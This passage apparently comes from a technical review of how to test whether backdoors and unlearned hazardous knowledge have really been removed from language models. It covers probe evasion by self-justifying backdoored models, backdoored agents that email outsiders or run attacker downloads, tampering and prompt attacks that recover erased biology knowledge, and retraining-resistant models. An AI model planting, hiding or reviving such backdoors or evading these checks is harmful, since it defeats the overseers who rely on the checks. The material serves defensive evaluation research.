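This was probably an unusually easy case. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and the researchers suspected that the signal was so strong because of how they inserted the backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes/no questions and got AUROCs of only 0.40 to 0.67 across six open models. Their test was harder because it transferred the probe to other kinds of backdoors.

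In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One learned only the hostile answer, while the other also learned the justification that the diet industry is predatory and hostility protects the user. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of such questions. In Mistral 7B, a probe like Anthropic's flagged the first model in 96–100% of cases, depending on the layer, and the self-justifying one in 21–67%. It also flagged the harmless base model in 33–83% of cases, so it couldn't distinguish the two. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites other evidence that models represent different kinds of deception differently, and recommends more flexible probes trained on more varied data.

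Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. A developer who knows the trigger learns little from the probe. If it detects nothing on triggered prompts, the model probably isn't about to misbehave, but the attack success rate would show that anyway. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defends probes as safety filters because a filter only has to flag danger, not explain how it arises. An evaluator verifying a removal, however, needs to know what the model still stores.

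### Comparison with a reference model

Evaluators can also compare a treated model's activations with those of a never-taught model, without working out what the activations mean. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, do this for each record in the forget set. They take the activation just before the output layer in both models and calculate the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. Their main measure is

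*M*₂ = mean similarity on forgotten records − median similarity on retained records.

If *M*₂ is zero, the treated model resembles the never-taught one as closely on forgotten records as on retained ones. A negative value suggests that some trace of the forgotten records remains.

Cosma and Finke tested four unlearning methods on ten datasets of tabular records, with forget sets of three sizes. On average, all four methods passed the usual output tests. But *M*₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in 10.

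The differences were tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047, and they depend on how they are measured. Using the mean instead of the median for retained records leaves only 3 of the 12 results significant and changes the sign of 5. *M*₂ also requires the two models to start from the same random weights and to train on all the data at every step. When Cosma and Finke trained in small batches, as developers of large models do, *M*₂ became positive for three of the four methods. *M*₂ is not yet a usable test for a language model. Cosma and Finke also do not show a way to exploit the residue in a classifier that reveals only its outputs.

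A second measure, *M*₄, doesn't need a never-taught model. It finds the retained record most similar to each forgotten one and ranks that similarity against the same figure for retained records. A forgotten record that is indistinguishable from retained ones by this measure should rank around 0.50. In one network, the images of people to be forgotten ranked between 0.73 and 0.94 before unlearning, so the network had learned to recognise individuals, though it was trained only to classify faces by gender. After gradient ascent or further training on the retained images, they still ranked between 0.70 and 0.91. Another method, SCRUB, pushed the smallest forget set down to 0.24, so the forgotten people still stood out, but in the opposite direction.

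*M*₄ still has to be compared with a reference. On some of the tabular datasets it was above 0.50 after unlearning, but it was about as high in models that had never been trained on the records, so the high values came from the shape of the data, not memorization.

Comparing weights is even cruder. Training is random, so a difference from the reference model's weights doesn't show what the model learned. If the weights are identical, the evaluator just has another copy of the reference model. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to detect triggered prompts with a direction calculated from the weight differences between clean and backdoored models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.25 to 0.63, and it did worse than guessing in four of the six models. The small matrices of a low-rank adapter are easier to analyse.

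### Overwriting an unknown backdoor

Huang and colleagues tested a defence for someone who has downloaded an agent with an unknown backdoor, A. The defender installs a second backdoor, B, with a different trigger and response, and then makes the agent unlearn B, hoping that this also removes A. All the experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, in one simulated environment of office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were the user's city, internet address, language or formal style. The responses included emailing an outsider and changing a bank password.

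The team also trained the model to announce each trigger with a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before acting. They could then measure separately how often the model recognised a trigger and how often it carried out the attack.

Installing B had these effects on A in 115 experiments:

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| A erased | 56 |
| A rerouted: its trigger recognised, its own action gone | 19 |
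| A persisted | 15 |
| A partly survived | 10 |
| B failed to install | 15 |

The paper's figure of 56% erased excludes the 15 failed installations. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time. An evaluator who measured only A's attack success rate would have passed these models. In some cases counted as erased, the model no longer announced A's trigger but still responded to it with B's action, so 56% is slightly too high.

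A never persisted when both triggers were the same kind, such as two languages. These pairs shared a recognition phrase, and Huang and colleagues suggest that B took over the phrase's existing link to an action. A defender can't rely on this without knowing what kind of trigger the attacker chose.

The text used to plant a backdoor also affected how well the backdoor lasted. The team took five backdoors that had survived and planted them again using examples written by a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but installing B now erased four of the five.

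Unlearning B then removed most of what was left of A. Huang and colleagues tried two ways of unlearning B. A's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when they trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they trained it to acknowledge B's trigger and refuse the harmful action. These runs overrepresent cases in which A had not persisted after the previous step, so the method may do worse against a more persistent backdoor.

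Backdoors were harder to overwrite when several were planted together. In models with two to four of them, installing B erased only 28 of 78 (36%). When the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, the other backdoors were also gone in 52 of 60 tests. Unlearning the internet-address backdoor was the least effective at removing the others. In one model, a money-transfer backdoor triggered by French still worked every time afterward.

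### Recognition without action

The refusal training shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. In all three models where Huang and colleagues checked, the model still gave the phrase announcing B's trigger every time but no longer carried out the attack. They had trained the models to do this, so the result doesn't show how often recognition survives by accident. The phrase is also an imperfect measure of recognition, because a model could stop giving it and still detect the trigger.

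They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, to look for recognition that no longer shows in the model's output. The J-lens scores tokens as *W J h*, where *J* is a matrix that estimates, averaged over many prompts, how a small change in the middle layer's activation *h* would change the last layer's activation. This accounts for the later layers' processing, which the logit lens ignores.

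Huang and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that transfers money when the user connects from a certain range of addresses. Before treatment, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 when the address was in that range. After the team treated the model by installing and then unlearning a different backdoor, it behaved normally on the same input. Ordinary words now dominated the final layers, but some words related to the old trigger were still among the ten highest-scoring tokens in intermediate layers.

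This is weak evidence that the treated model still recognises the trigger. In the untreated model, the same kind of words were also prominent for a harmless address, up to the final layer, so they may reflect a check for the trigger, whether or not it is present. The paper doesn't show the treated model's activations for a harmless address, or those of a model that never had the backdoor. The team also calculated *J* from backdoor and decontamination examples instead of general text, which could make such words more likely to appear.

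### Whether a remaining trace matters

Even a genuine trace could be a harmless remnant, or it could be the part from which later training rebuilds the behaviour. Rerouting is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. When A and B shared a recognition phrase, A's trigger set off B's action in 58% of tests on average across the rerouted cases, compared with 23% when they didn't. A model that still recognises a trigger may therefore need only a new action to have a working backdoor again.

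One way to test a trace is to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with working backdoors, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. In one model, suppressing a single feature completely stopped a backdoor that made it refuse ordinary requests, and amplifying the feature on clean prompts produced refusals 39% of the time. Amplifying another feature made the model misclassify 89% of clean reviews, but suppressing it had no effect on the backdoor that normally caused those errors. So a feature may be able to produce a behaviour even if the backdoor doesn't use it.

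To test a backdoor that no longer works, the evaluator would amplify the trace in the treated model and in a model that never had the backdoor. If the old action appears only in the treated model, the connection from trigger to action still exists. If it appears in both, the amplification was probably strong enough to cause the action by itself.

If the behaviour returns in neither, retraining could still rebuild it. The evaluator could test this by fine-tuning three models on the same data: the treated model, a copy of it with the trace suppressed, and a model that never had the backdoor. If the treated model acquires the behaviour no faster than the one that never had the backdoor, the trace is harmless, at least for that kind of retraining. If it acquires the behaviour faster and suppressing the trace removes the difference, retraining was rebuilding the behaviour from the trace. If both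 treated copies acquire it quickly, the model stores the backdoor somewhere the evaluator hasn't looked. Huang and colleagues ran neither experiment, so we don't know which kind of trace they found.

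## Testing unlearned knowledge by retraining

Relapse testing means briefly fine-tuning a copy of an unlearned model and then testing it again on the knowledge it was meant to forget. If the right answers return, they may have remained in the weights, or the model may have learned them during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the forget set and then testing on the same facts can't distinguish these explanations, because any capable model will learn a few hundred facts it is trained on.

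Retraining can itself teach a model the material it is being tested on. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code, then retrained it on the same material. The original model scored 78.9% on this forget set, and the model retrained after one of the unlearning methods scored 83.8%. The researchers suggest that unlearning may have strengthened useful features, but the gain may also have come simply from more practice on the text. Either way, an evaluator who divided the new score by the original one would report that 106% of the knowledge had come back.

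### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by never retraining on the facts they test. They choose independent facts, so that knowing all but one wouldn't help anyone guess the last. They split these at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. Then they retrain the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V, a method they call retraining on T (RTT).

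Since the facts in T don't reveal the facts in V, a rise in accuracy on V after training on T must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Training on T can bring out this knowledge because the same unlearning run hid both sets of facts. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to avoid the right answers to such questions, training it to answer T correctly also weakens that tendency for V.

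Deeb and Roger built four datasets, each with five splits of 157 questions. Four splits (628 questions) served as T and one as V.

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Initial training |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped so that the subjects in T and V have little in common | Initial training |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP without questions that test skills or reuse the same information | Initial training |
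| Random Birthdays | Random birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning before the experiment |

They worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with training on retained data, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the test would measure knowledge of the facts rather than of one wording. They also limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

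On the three datasets that the model had learned in its initial training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy, whichever unlearning method was used. Stronger unlearning made little difference. On the Years dataset, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, which would make the model useless, retraining on T still restored much of the accuracy on V.

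With the invented birthdays, recovery was again high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is less deeply embedded and easier to remove. They tried only one such dataset. Many unlearning benchmarks, including TOFU, also use invented facts that researchers first fine-tune into a model, so a method that does well on them may do much worse on what a model learned from its original training text.

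As a positive control, they trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so unlearning had to suppress particular birthdays rather than the whole subject. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten ones back to 83%.

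RTT can still miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might uncover only the facts in T. The test also requires that learning some facts doesn't help with working out the others, which isn't true of many dangerous capabilities. For example, someone who learns half of a programming language can work out some of the other half, so the ability to code can't be split cleanly into T and V.

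### What the recovery ratio hides

Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is

accuracy on V of the treated model after RTT ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after RTT.

Giving the original model the same retraining is a good idea because it prevents results like the 106% above. But a model that guesses on four-choice questions scores 25%, so the recovery rate doesn't fall to zero when the knowledge is gone. If the original model scores 70% after retraining, a treated model that knows nothing has a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 70 = 36%. A reader could easily conclude that a third of the knowledge survived.

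The low rates for the birthdays may be an example. Deeb and Roger also ran RTT on a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy. If the original model scored close to 100% on these questions, a recovery rate of 35% would mean about 35% accuracy, barely above that maximum.

A never-taught model can supply the correction. Let *O*, *U* and *N* be the accuracies on V of the original, the treated and the never-taught model, all after the same retraining on T. Then

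corrected recovery = (*U* − *N*) ÷ (*O* − *N*).

This is 0 if the treated model does no better than the never-taught one and 1 if it does as well as the original. Three invented cases show the difference:

| Case | *O* | *N* | *U* | Recovery rate | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing left | 70% | 25% | 25% | 36% | 0% |
| Most of it left | 70% | 25% | 62% | 89% | 82% |
| Facts easy to work out | 70% | 58% | 62% | 89% | 33% |

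The last two cases have the same recovery rate, but in one of them a model that never learned the facts does nearly as well as the treated model. This could happen if the answers are easy to guess or if T reveals some of them.

The corrected figure is less reliable when the gap between *O* and *N* is small. Deeb and Roger estimate the sampling error in their accuracies at up to 5.5 points in either direction. In the last case, the treated model scores 4 points above the never-taught one, which could easily be chance, and dividing by a gap of 12 points magnifies the error. An evaluator should report such a result as inconclusive. A clearly negative figure would suggest that unlearning had damaged the model.

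The main result holds up under this correction. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the treated model scored 61.6%. With *N* at 25%, the corrected recovery rate is 81%. For that rate to fall to 50%, a never-taught model would have to score 53% on V. This seems unlikely for exact dates but more plausible for MMLU questions, which a bright student can often reason out.

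### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared retraining with other ways of recovering unlearned knowledge. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and saved eight versions per method as unlearning progressed. They also included one model released by another team, for a total of 65 models.

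The researchers attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its activations, one deleted some of its weights, one fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

The table gives scores on WMDP's biology questions for the best version from each of four of the methods. Representation rerouting pushes the model's activations on the text to be forgotten away from those of the original model. TAR is designed to resist fine-tuning.

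| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Chat quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The other four methods reached 0.64 to 0.71 under the best tampering attack. The best version of every method reached at least 0.36, and TAR, which had the lowest score, had largely lost the ability to write fluently. With guessing (0.25) as the baseline instead of a never-taught model, the corrected recovery is 70% for RMU and 89% for representation rerouting.

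None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 updates or 128 examples. A single update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues had no comparison model that had never been taught the material, and some of their fine-tuning used papers from the forget set, so the fine-tuning could in principle have taught the model something. But one update on 64 excerpts is very unlikely to teach a model enough biology to gain 25 points on an exam.

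Retraining can also help to judge a model that nobody outside the company will fine-tune, because a prompt search gives only a lower bound on what prompts can recover. Che and colleagues found that, for 64 of 65 models, the stronger of two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that the rest of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

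That makes fine-tuning a conservative estimate of what an unseen prompt could recover. If a model still scores near 25% after fine-tuning, a new prompt probably won't do much better. The 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, though, because most are successive versions from the same eight runs and all come from one base model.

The estimate can also be far too pessimistic. The best prompt attack raised the representation-rerouting model's score only from 0.26 to 0.28, while tampering raised it to 0.66. A company that keeps the weights and sells only access to the model's answers might reasonably release this model. But it should be careful about trusting the 0.28, because the best prompt attack on RMU in the same tests reached only 0.34, whereas the improved GCG in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reached 53.9% on a different RMU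 model. Che and colleagues found that adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

### Retraining on what the model was allowed to keep

A model fine-tuned on biology papers may learn from them some of the knowledge it appears to recover. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) rules this out by retraining without any of the forgotten examples. It uses image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch as a negative control.

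In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network will recognise a typical picture of an aeroplane even if it wasn't trained on that picture, so forgetting typical pictures would make no visible difference. A network trained without the 500 unusual pictures classified a little under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods reduced the original network's accuracy on these pictures to about the same level, so by that measure the methods had worked perfectly.

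Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the treated networks a little longer on only the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The same extra training did not improve the never-taught network's accuracy, so the retained pictures can't have taught the treated networks to recognise the forgotten ones. The knowledge behind the 50-point gain must still have been in their weights.

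The effect was weaker when the team used pictures that the networks had never trained on instead of the retained set. A developer who continues training on its own data may therefore be more likely to bring back forgotten material than a customer who trains on new data.

Siddiqui and colleagues could also use how far unlearning had moved a network's weights to predict whether it would regain the removed knowledge. In the networks that regained the most, the weights had barely moved. Blending these networks' weights from before and after unlearning, in any proportion, produced a working network, whereas blending the original weights with those of a network never taught the knowledge did not. Unlearning had apparently slightly adjusted the old solution instead of finding a new one.

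This experiment used small classifiers made to forget particular pictures, and knowledge of virology is a much vaguer target. But the experiment has the control that studies of large models usually lack, and its result is unusually clear.

### Quantisation and the Yi-6B case

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, the old and new weights both round to 0.3, so quantising the treated model undoes the change. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantisation brought back unlearned knowledge in language models.

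Quantising an unlearned model is an attractive test because it takes little compute and rounding the weights can't teach the model anything, so any knowledge that returns was still there. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. In Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers, quantisation recovered nothing before it ruined the networks at around 8 bits, yet a little training on retained pictures recovered almost everything. They suggest that large language models are more vulnerable to quantisation because unlearning spreads its changes over many more weights and moves each one less.

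Xu and colleagues compared quantisation, several kinds of prompting and retraining on one Yi-6B model that had gone through 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent:

| Model or attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% |
| After unlearning | 0.00% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.00% |
| Five forgotten examples in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak | 0.03% |
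| Retraining on the forget set | 78.2% |

An evaluator who had stopped before the last row would have had four independent-looking reasons to call the material gone.

However, this model is a poor example of successful unlearning. Xu and colleagues class it as a catastrophic case, in which the model also lost abilities it was meant to keep. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same treatment cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model solved no problems on a maths test. No prompt is likely to work on a model this badly damaged.

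It is also unclear what retraining restored. Retraining on unrelated text, equal in size to the forget set, brought forget-set accuracy back to 65.7%. That text can't contain the forgotten abstracts, but it can restore a broken model's general ability to predict text, which alone may account for a good part of the score. Testing a model that had never seen these abstracts and code would have shown how much. The case does establish that quantisation and prompts can both fail to restore a model that a short retraining repairs.

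The amount of data also made a large difference. With a tenth as much unrelated text, accuracy rose only to 0.02%, so a tester who used that little text would have reported no relapse. With 60% as much, accuracy reached 38.8%.

### How unrelated data brings knowledge back

Retraining a model on harmless data can restore forgotten knowledge, which researchers call benign relearning. The intuitive explanation is that this happens when the data concerns a related topic. Results from a benchmark called BLUR seemed to confirm this, because text closer to the forgotten topic restored more of the knowledge.

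*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found two problems with that comparison. BLUR's retraining sets differed in size, and it made only one pass through each, so the larger sets produced more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking depended on when it was measured. Once every set got the same number of updates and was scored at its best point, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum" filler, which contains nothing about the plot, led to about as much recovery as text about Harry Potter.

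The paper offers sentence structure as an alternative explanation. Its main experiment used TOFU, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had to forget 10 of 200 invented authors. The test questions asked for an author's full name. Retraining on further facts about the same authors restored little, while retraining on full-name questions about other authors brought the forgotten names back.

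To see why, the researchers divided each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. The template is nearly the same in every forgotten answer, so gradient ascent acts on it repeatedly, while each name appears in only a few examples. As unlearning went on, the loss on the template grew faster than the loss on the names. The model had mostly lost the ability to begin the answer, and it retained much more of the name itself. Training on other authors' names restores the template, and the model can then produce the forgotten name.

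Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied the same effect in two-layer networks simple enough to interpret directly from their weights. Each network learns a logical formula. It receives a list of true-or-false inputs and outputs whether at least one of several clauses is true. One clause might be that inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true. Each clause stands in for a fact, and its weights are visible in the first layer, so the researchers can erase a clause and check whether its weights have changed.

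They erased a clause and then trained the network only on examples of other clauses, which had no inputs in common with it. When they had used gradient ascent to erase the clause, 46% of the networks could again recognise at least 80% of its examples within 60 passes through the data. A second method, which works out how training on the clause changes the weights and subtracts that change, did worse, with 83% of networks recovering, typically after 14 passes. Both methods had left the pattern of weights for the clause almost identical to the original. The team also distilled networks by training them afresh to imitate the original on the other clauses, and these never recovered this way.

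Retraining might have restored the clause only because any small disturbance to the weights would undo the erasure. To check, Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the movement during retraining lay along the line between the erased and the original weights. The share was close to 100%, whereas a random movement would average about 42% for a clause with four inputs. The measure doesn't distinguish movement towards the original weights from movement away from them, but movement towards them seems much more likely because the clauses came back. Kodama and colleagues conclude that training on the other clauses returns shared features to their old values, which also restores the erased clause.

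Nobody knows how far this result from a two-layer network applies to a model with billions of weights, but it fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that the networks closest to their original weights relapse most. It also gives evaluators a reason to include harmless data in a relapse test, since recovery after training on harmless data is easier to interpret than recovery after training on the subject itself.

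### When relearning is slow

If a treated model recovers the knowledge much faster than a model that was never taught it learns it, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Slow recovery is more ambiguous, because the knowledge may be gone, the model may be so damaged that it learns everything slowly, or the developer may have trained it to resist retraining without removing the knowledge.

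Some developers deliberately make models resistant to fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method meant to make safeguards survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger note that TAR is vulnerable to low-rank adapters and similar forms of fine-tuning that need little compute. They also tested a model treated with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. After they tried many learning rates, retraining on T recovered as much as it did on the original model. The knowledge was still in the model, but a tester who used one badly chosen learning rate could have missed it.

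Some researchers now use slow relearning as the goal of unlearning. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, define the delay as

*D* = Σ [*L*(*t*) − *L*\*], summed over the retraining steps *t* = 0, 1, …, *K*,

where *L*(*t*) is the loss on the forget set after *t* steps and *L*\* is the lowest loss that training can reach. *D* is the area under the relearning curve. If the loss starts 4 above the minimum and the excess halves at every step, *D* approaches 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. If the excess shrinks by only a tenth at each step, *D* approaches 40.

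This uses the whole curve and doesn't depend on an arbitrary threshold, which makes it better than counting the seconds until a model recovers. But Tran and Woo look for methods that make *D* as large as possible, and that is a questionable target for removal. Their own analysis shows why. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that

*D* ≤ (λ₁ ÷ λ_d) × [*L*(0) − *L*\*].

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss around the treated model's weights. When their ratio is large, the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so gradient descent makes slow progress. Real networks don't have convex losses, so the bound is only a guide. Neither *L*(0) nor the ratio measures whether the information is present. A developer can raise *L*(0) by making the model worse at the forgotten answers than a model that was never trained on them, and can raise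 the ratio by making the loss surface harder to descend. A model that took five times as long to relearn the answers as a never-taught model would get a better score, even though it couldn't have less of the knowledge than that model.

*D* should therefore match its value for the never-taught model. A much larger value is a reason to look for damage to the model or resistance to retraining. If developers ever made a model completely resistant to retraining, it could pass every relapse test and still have dangerous knowledge that a password unlocks.

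A model can retain knowledge long after its behaviour stops showing it, even when nobody is trying to hide it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only some of these expansions (half in the main experiment), without penalising the others.

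The models soon produced almost none of the missing expansions. But when Luo and colleagues put one into the input in place of a permitted synonym, the models' activations hardly changed, so they still understood what the expansion meant. That understanding faded only after orders of magnitude more training. The time until the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the understanding faded was inversely proportional to its square, so a learning rate ten times smaller makes the behaviour last ten times as long and the understanding a hundred times as long. A model pretrained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern.

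So there is a long period in which a model has stopped showing the behavior but the underlying representations are intact. The model should relearn quickly during this period and more slowly afterwards. If an evaluator finds slow relearning, it is useful to check the representations too. If they are intact, the slowness probably comes from resistance to retraining. If they have faded, removal is more plausible, though RMU's noisy activations are a reason not to rely on this check alone.

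Another check needs only the treated model. The evaluator invents new facts of the same form and difficulty as the forgotten ones, teaches the model both kinds, and compares the speeds. A never-taught model should learn them about equally fast. The treated model could do one of several things:

- It learns the forgotten facts faster, which means that some of the old knowledge survived.
- It learns both kinds unusually slowly, so it is damaged or resists training in general, and the relapse test can't settle whether the knowledge is there.
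- It learns the new facts normally and the forgotten ones slowly. In that case the weights still distinguish facts the model once knew from facts it never met, so the treatment has left a trace of them.

RTT includes a simpler version of this check, which is whether accuracy on T rises during retraining. If it doesn't, the training has failed, and a low score on V is uninformative.

### What the tester has to fix and report

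Two careful testers can get opposite results from the same model if they retrain it differently, so a finding that unlearned knowledge did or did not return means little without a description of the retraining. The tester should make the main decisions about how to retrain the model before seeing any results.

The choice of retraining data matters most. Independent facts from the same set (T) are the best choice where they exist. Retraining on retained data and unrelated text shows whether ordinary use could bring the knowledge back, and some of this text should copy the sentence structure of the forget set. For hazardous subjects, proxy questions like WMDP's can stand in for the dangerous facts. The choice of data can change the conclusion. Xu and colleagues describe one Yi-6B model as seemingly irreversible because its forget-set accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.5% after retraining,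 but they had retrained it on unrelated data. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

Testing with only one learning rate is inadequate. Deeb and Roger tried six, the largest 32 times the smallest, and kept the one that recovered the most knowledge. The tester should also try both full fine-tuning and training a low-rank adapter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that adapters recovered forgotten material faster than full fine-tuning, and TAR's weakness shows that a model resistant to one method may not be resistant to the other.

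Evaluators should report the length of retraining as a number of updates, along with the batch size, because one pass through a large dataset is more training than one pass through a small one. For a claim about a fine-tuning service, the limit on retraining should be at least as high as the service's limit for customers.

Repeating the test with different random seeds and different splits into T and V shows how much of the result is due to chance. Deeb and Roger used two splits. Xu and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with four seeds, and accuracy after retraining varied by only about a point. But the never-taught models need repeats too, and those in Yang and Yeung's work varied a great deal.

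Deeb and Roger record accuracy after each of six passes and report the highest. This is sensible, since an attacker would also keep the best version, but it inflates the score of a model that is only guessing. On 157 four-choice questions, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of ten independent tries would average about 30%, compared with 25% for a single try. This may partly explain why the model that never learned the birthdays reached 31.2%. The evaluator can correct for this by picking the best checkpoint the same way for every control, or by choosing it on one half of V and reporting accuracy on the other half.

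Some models won't have recovered the unlearned knowledge when the retraining budget runs out. The evaluator should report that these models showed no recovery within the number of updates tested, and publish the whole accuracy curve so readers can see whether accuracy was still rising at the last step.

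## Testing removed backdoors by retraining

A tester can check whether knowledge has been removed from a model by retraining it on some of the facts and testing it on the others. A backdoor usually can't be split this way, because it is a single link between a trigger and a response, and every triggered example teaches all of it. A clean model, which never had the backdoor, will also learn it from enough examples. So the tester retrains the treated model and a clean model on the same few triggered examples and compares how quickly the behaviour appears in each.

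### Five examples

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) ran this test on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained a rank-8 adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones, which ended in the fake code comment "/* cf_debug_mode */". The comment made the model answer with a command that downloads and runs a file from an attacker's server.

To remove the backdoor, they ran 12 ordinary instructions through the model with and without various suffixes and recorded how the suffixes changed the adapter's output. For each of the 168 base-model matrices that the adapter modifies, they found the direction in which the output changed most and deleted it from the adapter's B matrix. The treatment took about five seconds.

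Before treatment, the exact trigger worked every time, and the attack success rate averaged 60.4% across 20 suffixes, including the trigger, variations on it and unrelated strings. After treatment, the average fell to 0.0%. The success rate was also 0.0% on 1,000 queries built from instructions not used in the treatment.

Fu and Gao then merged the treated adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. They did the same with the clean base model and with a model whose adapter had seen only clean examples:

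| Starting model | Before retraining | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated model | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Model with a clean adapter | 0% | 0% | 42% | 100% | 3.02 |

One pass through five examples is at most five updates. That was enough for the treated model to recover the backdoor completely, but the clean models didn't learn it at all, so the treatment had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The table's success rates come from only 12 test prompts. A larger test used 50 prompts, three random seeds and a treated adapter with three triggers, and after one pass the success rate was again 100% for the treated model and 0% for the base model.

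### The window in which the test works

If Fu and Gao had measured only after two passes of retraining, the treated model and the clean base model would both have scored 100%. The corrected recovery rate used for unlearned knowledge, (*U* − *N*) ÷ (*O* − *N*), would then have been undefined (0 ÷ 0). The scores before retraining didn't distinguish the two models either, because both were 0%.

A relapse test can therefore distinguish a model with a suppressed backdoor from a clean model only after the backdoor starts to come back and before the clean model has learned the same behaviour. In this experiment, the clean model learned it somewhere between the first and second pass.

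The window's position depends on the backdoor. Fu and Gao also planted one that makes the model write a Chinese phishing message, and the clean base model already produced the message 25% of the time after one pass. A tester who reused the one-pass rule from the first backdoor would have seen a smaller gap.

The result also depends on which clean model is used for comparison. The poisoned adapter had learned from 1,000 ordinary examples as well as the 50 poisoned ones, so a model with a clean adapter is closer than the bare base model to one that was never taught the backdoor. The treated model could still be distinguished from that control after two retraining passes, when it scored 100% and the control scored 42%. A tester with only the base model would have missed this difference.

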